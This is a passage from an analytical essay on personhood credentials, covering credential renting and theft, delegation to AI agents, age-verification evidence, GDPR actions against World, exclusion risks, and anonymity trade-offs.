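Rechecking people periodically makes a one-off sale less valuable, but Idena's experience shows that it doesn't stop renting, because the operator can pay the same person to come back. Repeated checks also burden honest people. During the study, Idena held its tests at 13:30 UTC, which was 5:30 or 6:30 a.m. in California. Members who missed or failed several in a row lost their accounts and their locked earnings. If an honest person has a 2% chance of missing any one check, they have a 22% chance of missing at least one in a year of monthly checks, and a 65% chance if the checks are weekly. An issuer can forgive the first miss, but that also gives a thief more time to use a stolen proof.

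Binding a credential to a device makes the credential harder to copy. A chip in Nadia's phone can sign challenges without ever releasing the secret key, so a thief has to take the phone or control it remotely. Someone willing to rent out a credential can still leave the phone plugged in for another person to use, much as Christina Chapman did with employers' laptops for North Korean workers. Binding also makes losing a phone a bigger problem for honest users, and it may exclude people with old or shared phones.

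A site could also ask for a face match at each login. World's white paper proposed running the match on the user's own phone, but conceded that nobody could be sure the phone was running the right software or that the camera's picture was real. And a person who rents out their proof can look into the camera whenever the operator asks.

Short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If thefts happen at random times and nobody cancels the credential, one that lasts a year will work for another six months on average, and one that lasts a month for about two weeks. Monthly expiry can also make the attacker spend the $20,000 every month, or $240,000 a year. But if renewal requires a visit, a housebound patient has to arrange twelve visits a year instead of one. If renewal takes only a tap on the phone, it requires almost no effort from honest people but does little to stop a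 thief who has the phone.

Porcelli describes two designs, not yet implemented, that would make renting riskier for the owner. One reveals who owns a set of tokens if anybody uses too many of them in one place. The other lets a renter steal the owner's whole secret, even if the owner meant to rent out only limited use. These designs might deter people who value their credentials, but they would not have deterred the Idena participants who never knew they had a key.

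For the illness forum, a key bound to the phone and monthly renewal without a visit seem worth the trouble. A face match at every login doesn't seem worth it, because it would put off members who came for privacy and would barely inconvenience someone renting a proof.

### Agents that act with permission

Many people will have honest reasons to hand a proof to software. Nadia might want an agent to book her medical appointments, or to turn her dictated notes into forum posts on days when typing hurts. World notes in PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* that sites that block bots also block an assistant trying to book a restaurant table. Several systems let such an agent identify itself, but they give the site different information.

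| System | What the site learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whose key signed the agent's request | Who the user is, or what they allowed |
| Authenticated delegation | Which user authorised the agent, and for what | Whether that user has other accounts |
| World's AgentKit | That an enrolled human registered the agent, and which other agents are theirs | The human's name, or what they asked for |
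| Porcelli's tokens | That a person vouches for the visitor | Whether the visitor is an agent |

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent signs the requests it sends to a site. The operator publishes a public key at a standard web address, and the agent's request can include its location. The site then fetches the key and checks the signature. TinyFish points out that the signature protects only the parts of the request that it lists. At a minimum these are the site's name and a few details such as the time, so a valid signature may not show that the agent asked for a particular page or wrote the attached text. The working group has left the user's identity out of scope.

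*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents (2025)* links an agent to its user through three signed records. The first, issued by the service where Nadia logs in, identifies her account. The second describes the agent. Nadia signs the third, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act for her. A clinic's booking system can check that the three records are consistent before it lets the agent make an appointment.

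*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0 (2025)* gives an example of how narrow such permission can be. For 24 hours, an email assistant may read and draft messages and view a calendar. It isn't permitted to send messages, so a mail service that follows the record should refuse to send any for it. This approach suits a clinic or a bank better than the illness forum, because it ties the agent to an account that the login service can identify.

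Permission gets harder to check when agents hire other agents. Suppose Nadia's assistant asks a travel program to book a train, and that program asks a third program to pay. Each program should have no more authority than the one before it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that OAuth, the common standard for giving one service access to another, handles a single step well but not a chain like this. The paper also found no country with a legal framework for who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. A valid record of what Nadia allowed would at least help a court work out whether the mistake was hers.

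World launched AgentKit with the crypto company Coinbase in March 2026 to show that there is a human behind an agent. Nadia would visit an Orb once and register a digital wallet for her agents in a directory called AgentBook. A site that checks the directory gets an anonymous number for her, which is the same for all her agents. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents with the same human share one allowance of free uses, and that an unregistered agent can pay instead. Counting humans makes more sense than counting agents, since anyone can run a thousand copies of an agent.

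AgentKit doesn't show that the person who enrolled is the one behind a later action. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, describes the Orb scan as a one-time check. If Nadia rents out her registered wallet, the renter's agents will count as hers. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since launched tools for banks that include liveness checks. A liveness check when a customer approves a payment could show that a live person was present at that moment, which a one-time scan can't.

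### Does an agent with a human behind it count as a human?

A shop usually doesn't need proof that an AI agent represents a unique person, as long as the card's owner authorised the purchase. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes a system from American Express, announced in April 2026, in which cardholders choose which agents may buy for them and review pending purchases in an app. The shop needs to count people only when it rations something. If it has 500 jackets and allows one per customer, a customer with two agents should still get only one jacket. A World Foundation engineer argues in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that charging a fee can't replace such a limit for concert tickets, because resellers will pay it.

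A limit per human would expose one kind of manipulation on a forum. In an article carried by MEXC, World gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few people used swarms of agents to promote particular crypto tokens. If every agent had carried its owner's number, readers could have seen how few people were involved.

But members of the illness forum also want to hear from people who have had the illness. They get that from an agent that types up Nadia's notes, but not from one that invents sympathetic replies overnight, though Nadia is behind both. The forum could let her agent post labelled messages under her pseudonym, so that a ban applies to both her and the agent. It should also limit how often an account may post, since software can write hundreds of messages a day. The label depends on her honesty, because a token or pseudonym looks the same whether she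 or her agent presents it.

Public consultations raise a harder problem. Suppose a city asks residents about closing a hospital, and 10,000 of them have told their agents to answer any consultation that affects their taxes. Each response has a different resident behind it, so a credential check would accept them all, but some of those residents may not know that the hospital is at risk. Having an agent help put a view into words is no worse than having a friend do it, but the city should count a response only if the resident has seen and confirmed the final text. It should also judge the arguments separately from the number of responses. Confirmation doesn't prove that residents read the text, or that nobody paid or pressured them to approve it.

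Idena tried a stricter rule for its own votes, giving each pool a single vote however many accounts it held. In May 2022, accounts outside the pools made up about 27% of the network but had about 89% of the votes, which they used to change the rules against the puppeteers. The rule also took a separate vote away from anyone who had joined a pool for convenience. Similarly, if a city counted all the responses from one company's assistant as a single response, residents who had used that assistant to write down their own views would not be counted separately.

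## What do these proofs cost in privacy, access and power?

The main argument for personhood credentials is that people will have to give up more privacy without them. Adler and colleagues expect AI-run accounts to put growing pressure on websites and public bodies. They argue that institutions without a private way to exclude those accounts may demand legal identities and link them to a complete record of what each person does online. Bailey (2024), one of the co-authors, adds in *Preserving Trust and Freedom in the Age of AI* that the credential would be optional for both people and sites.

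Sites are under pressure to find new ways to check visitors, since chatbots can pass as people and programs can solve most CAPTCHAs. Mozilla reports that many sites now ask new visitors for an email address or a login, or make them turn off their VPN. It's less certain that sites will demand full identification. A passport scan would reveal far more than these checks do and drive away more customers, so most businesses will probably avoid it unless a law or heavy fraud losses force them to require it.

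Sites that demand identification might not accept a credential instead. The law requires a bank to know its customers' names, and a social network that sells targeted advertising profits from knowing who its users are. The credential could replace a passport check only where the main purpose is to keep out machines and repeat accounts, as on the illness forum.

Critics reply that if a check is easy, sites that demanded none before will start to demand it. Suppose that, of 1,000 sites, 100 ask for a passport and 900 ask for nothing. Once an anonymous credential exists, 80 of the 100 accept it instead, but 400 of the 900 start to require it. Someone with a credential can now use 980 sites without giving a name, up from 900. Someone without one can use only 500, down from 900. Both sides can therefore be right, because people with the credential gain privacy while people without it lose access.

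### Evidence from age checks

Online age checks are the closest real example, because a site needs to know only whether each visitor is old enough, and could in principle learn that without a name. Since 2022, 25 US states, home to over 40% of the country's population, have passed laws requiring certain sites, mostly pornographic ones, to verify ages. In August 2025, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues loaded the home pages of a million popular sites through connections in Georgia and Texas, which had such laws, and New York, which did not (*Papers, Please*, 2026).

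In the states with mandates, over 60% of the sites with a detectable age check used one company, Yoti. Depending on the method, Yoti asks for a photo of the visitor's face, an identity document or a credit card. It also collects browser and device details that it doesn't need for checking age, and shares information with companies the visitor may never have heard of. One of these, the payment company Stripe, learned which site the visitor wanted to see. Yoti has since said it fixed this, according to *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech research team's own summary.

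The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, partly because it expected such companies to protect privacy. Online checks differ from a bartender's ID check, to which Yoti had compared them. A bartender hands the card back without keeping a copy, but a website's visitors can't see what happens to a photo after they upload it. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 18 states that forbid keeping personal information after the check and five that forbid keeping it at any time, though these rules help only if companies obey them.

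This supports part of the case for credentials. When the law required checks, sites bought intrusive ones. Cryptographers had already designed private ones, but few people could use them yet. A private credential therefore has to be ready before the law requires checks, and a law may have to make sites accept it. Florida already requires sites to offer an anonymous method. Porcelli notes that in April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to provide a more private age-check system by the end of the year. Europe may therefore soon offer a better test.

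Other results suggest that institutions are not eager to identify people. Minocha and colleagues detected age checks on only 13.7% of self-labeled adult sites in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas. The true shares are probably higher, because the crawl could miss checks that appear only at login. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) also found that most of the adult sites it examined in EU countries had no age check, even though the law required one.

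There is some evidence that checks spread. The crawl found them on over 500 sites in New York, about a third as many as in Georgia or Texas. Most of these sites fell under other states' laws, so their owners may have found it easier to check everyone. That extends checks to more people, but not to new kinds of site. Legislators, however, have applied age limits to new kinds of site. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) describes laws in Britain, Europe, Australia and the United States that keep children off social media or require a parent's permission. To enforce an age limit reliably, a site has to check adults too.

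### One identity per person

A well-designed personhood credential would give a site much less information than Yoti collects. The issuer may still hold enrolment records that thieves could steal, and a dishonest site could trick people into uploading a passport by telling them their credential needs renewing. The cryptography also doesn't hide people's network addresses or what they write. If Nadia mentions on the illness forum that she lives in a town of 50,000, and her illness affects one person in 10,000, only about five people fit the description.

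In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that limiting each person to one identity threatens pseudonymity even if the zero-knowledge proofs work perfectly. An ordinary person can now easily get about five Google accounts, and many people keep separate public and private accounts on the same social network. Buterin expects social networks to find it convenient to allow only one account per credential. If they did, a teacher who wanted to talk about her depression would have to say nothing or use the account that her pupils' parents follow.

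The limit also makes coercion more effective. The US government has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An applicant with several ordinary accounts can leave one out, and the official may never find it. But an official who forces Nadia to reveal the secret number in her credential can calculate her pseudonym on every site. Allowing each person five accounts per site wouldn't solve this, because the official could demand all five.

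A site can answer the first part of the objection by letting each credential open several accounts that nobody can link without the secret, although this gives attackers more accounts too. Coercion is harder to prevent. Buterin suggests a design in which the user can't calculate a pseudonym without the site's help, but a government might compel the site as well. One-time tokens avoid the problem because they don't create a permanent pseudonym, which is a good reason to prefer them wherever a site doesn't need lasting bans.

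In Buterin's ideal system, the cost of N identities would be proportional to N² instead of N. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times as many votes and has ten times as much to gain from each, so the total benefit is 100 times as large. The price should rise just as fast. If the first identity cost $2, five would cost $50 and 10,000 would cost $200 million. At a flat rate, 10,000 would cost $20,000.

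An issuer could charge these prices directly only if it knew which identities belonged to the same person. Buterin hopes that a mixture of issuers, none dominant, would come close, since each additional form of identification is usually harder to get than the last. The Ethereum Foundation's *Resilient plural identity* describes someone who uses one identity to vote, another for financial transactions and a third to post under a pseudonym, each from a different source. Such a mixture would help people who want a few separate identities, but it would do less against an attacker who rents them, because 10,000 strangers can each rent out their cheapest one.

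### Regulators' orders against World

Data protection authorities have objected mainly to how World handles biometric data. The most detailed decision comes from BayLDA, the authority in Bavaria, where World has its European headquarters. BayLDA announced it in December 2024 in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation*. In the decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text until May 2024, which breached the security rules in Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

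The authority also ordered the foundation to delete iris data it had collected through its European business since July 2023. In future, the foundation must get explicit consent to store and compare people's iris data (Articles 6 and 9) and let them have it erased (Article 17). It faces penalties of up to €440,000 in total if it disobeys the orders. BayLDA did not fine the foundation for the breaches themselves but reserved the right to do so.

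The foundation had argued that iris codes were not personal data, because it didn't link them to names and used them only to check that each person was unique. It also claimed a legitimate interest in protecting online services from fraud, which would have made consent unnecessary. Euronews (2024) reported that World appealed and asked for a ruling on whether its technology makes the data legally anonymous. World's chief privacy officer says in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* that the decision concerns processes the company has abandoned. That is only partly right, because the orders also cover the split codes that replaced the plain ones.

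The foundation's strongest argument was that having to rely on consent would defeat the purpose of the system. It said it already let users cancel their World ID and have their iris codes erased, at a significant cost. People can withdraw consent at any time, and if World then erased Nadia's iris data, it wouldn't recognise her when she came back for a second credential. World could cancel her first credential when it erased the data, so she would never hold two, but her old accounts would still exist and she could open new ones. A forum could stop her from using both by asking every member for a fresh proof each month. A banned member could still return after erasure, so erasure weakens the limit of one credential per person but doesn't make it useless.

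Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, stopped World's operations there in March 2024 under Article 66(1) of the GDPR, which allows urgent temporary measures. It acted partly because people had received too little information to give valid consent and couldn't withdraw it, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). The company accused the agency of circumventing EU law and spreading inaccurate claims. Spain's National Court upheld the measure because the public interest in data protection outweighed the company's interest.

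AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* reports that the company later made a legally binding commitment to stay closed. The company also announced age checks and a way to delete iris codes. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity sent the agency an update on its operations in Spain, and AEPD (2026) responded with a formal warning.

Spain's data regulator warned under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR that World's planned iris scans could breach the regulation. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law. World's Barcelona relaunch, planned for a few days later, was postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). Kenya temporarily suspended World's operations over privacy concerns,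 JURIST reports.

### People who can't get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Those are roughly a tenth and two-fifths of the world's population. Refugees may find it especially hard to get a credential based on government records, or to keep one when their residence or citizenship changes. People who lack a suitable phone, or share one with their family, may not be able to use such a credential.

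Iris scans don't require documents, but they exclude some people with eye injuries. If even one person in 1,000 couldn't give a usable scan, a worldwide system with no alternative would exclude about 8 million people.

Exclusion matters most for essential services. Suppose an emergency aid program receives 1,000 online applications, 50 of them fake. If 5% of the 950 real applicants can't present a credential, a compulsory check turns away about 48 people in need to stop 50 fakes. Many eligible people already miss out on benefits because applying is too complicated, and a credential could add another step.

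The best reply is that today's checks exclude many of the same people. Someone without a passport or bank card can't use services that ask for one, whereas a local organisation that knew a refugee personally might be able to issue a credential without asking for papers. This reply depends on sites accepting credentials from such organisations. As AI makes services more suspicious of strangers, people with no way to prove themselves could be worse off than now. Adler and colleagues also suggest that credentials are less likely to exclude people if they unlock extra features instead of the basic service.

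### Who could shut people out

Dozens of companies offered age checks, and no law made American websites choose Yoti, but the five most common companies covered over 70% of the sites that used one. Personhood credentials could become just as concentrated, because sites prefer a credential that most visitors have and visitors prefer one that most sites accept. Buterin thinks the greatest danger is an issuer with nearly the whole market, because sites could then demand its credential and accept no other.

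Critics fear that PACT, the browser token system, will create a trust oligopoly in which a few large companies decide who is welcome on the web. This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a site has 900 human visitors and 100 bots, and no bot has a token. If 10% of the people have tokens, bots make up 11% of the visitors without one, so blocking that group would be foolish. The bots' share rises to 53% if 90% of the people have tokens, and the site may then decide to block the group, including 90 real people. Harmless programs, such as those that copy pages for an archive, could lose access too.

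Mozilla replies that each site can choose whom to trust, and that new issuers can join without a dominant company's permission. The promised fallback for visitors without a token is less reassuring, because sites have less reason to keep CAPTCHAs once programs can solve them.

Mozilla also acknowledges that sites may stick to issuers they already know, which could create new gatekeepers. Another risk is that a company managing access for many sites could cut Nadia off from all of them because of something she did on one. Mozilla points out that sites with a shared login can already do this.

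Governments have more direct control. Georgia Tech researchers warn that if sites come to depend on digital driving licences, a state could cut citizens off from much of the internet by cancelling their licences. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents, or keep a foreign issuer's scanners out of the country. Even where everyone can enrol, the issuer may decide which sites can use the system. In India, for example, private companies need government approval to identify people by Aadhaar, the national identity number.

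Having several independent issuers would protect people from a bad one, and outside audits could expose an issuer that gave out false credentials. Neither would help much against a state that controls every issuer within its borders. Where courts are independent, a law could forbid cancelling credentials as a punishment and let people appeal before losing access. In a dictatorship, the only real protection may be sites that don't require a credential.

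### Real names and abuse

Real-name rules go further than personhood credentials because they connect accounts to legal identities. China has required online platforms to verify their users' identities since 2017. In 2025 it introduced a voluntary national identity service, which Adler and colleagues mention as a proposal. Users can log in with a number issued by the state, so a platform doesn't have to see their identity card, but the government can still find out whose number it is. A personhood credential is meant to prevent the government, as well as the platform, from connecting an account to a person's identity.

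Supporters of real-name rules expect people to behave better when they can be held responsible for what they post. This is hard to test in China, where censors also remove posts, so a fall in abuse might have nothing to do with names. South Korea is a clearer example. From 2007 it required large websites to verify commenters' identities. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, concluding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites. Collecting identities also created a target for thieves. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services.

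One country's experience suggests that requiring real names reduces abuse too little, if at all, to justify collecting everyone's identity, though a single case doesn't prove this. Some people are willing to be abusive under their own names. A personhood credential could make it harder for them to return after a ban, even though it wouldn't make them more polite.

### Leaving some places unverified

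Some defenders of free expression accept some deception to protect anonymity. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". On this view, anonymous spaces should not require any proof, even a private one. Most people can't check whether a blind signature hides their identity, and someone who risks prison for a post may stay silent if there is any doubt, which might do more harm than a few hundred bots.

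But bots can silence people too. A government could flood a dissidents' forum with thousands of fake members, and sellers of quack cures could do the same to a forum for sick people. Moderators can limit the damage by delaying posts from new accounts, requiring an invitation or charging for accounts. The forum Something Awful charged $10, which members lost if they were banned, but paying by card reveals a name to the card company.

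Whether a site needs a credential depends on whether it needs to count people. A newspaper that receives an anonymous leak can check the documents, so it doesn't matter how many accounts the source has. An online vote is worthless if one person can cast a thousand ballots. The illness forum needs to count people only when it elects moderators, so it could require a credential only for that. It could let anyone read and post, with moderators approving the first few posts from members without a credential.
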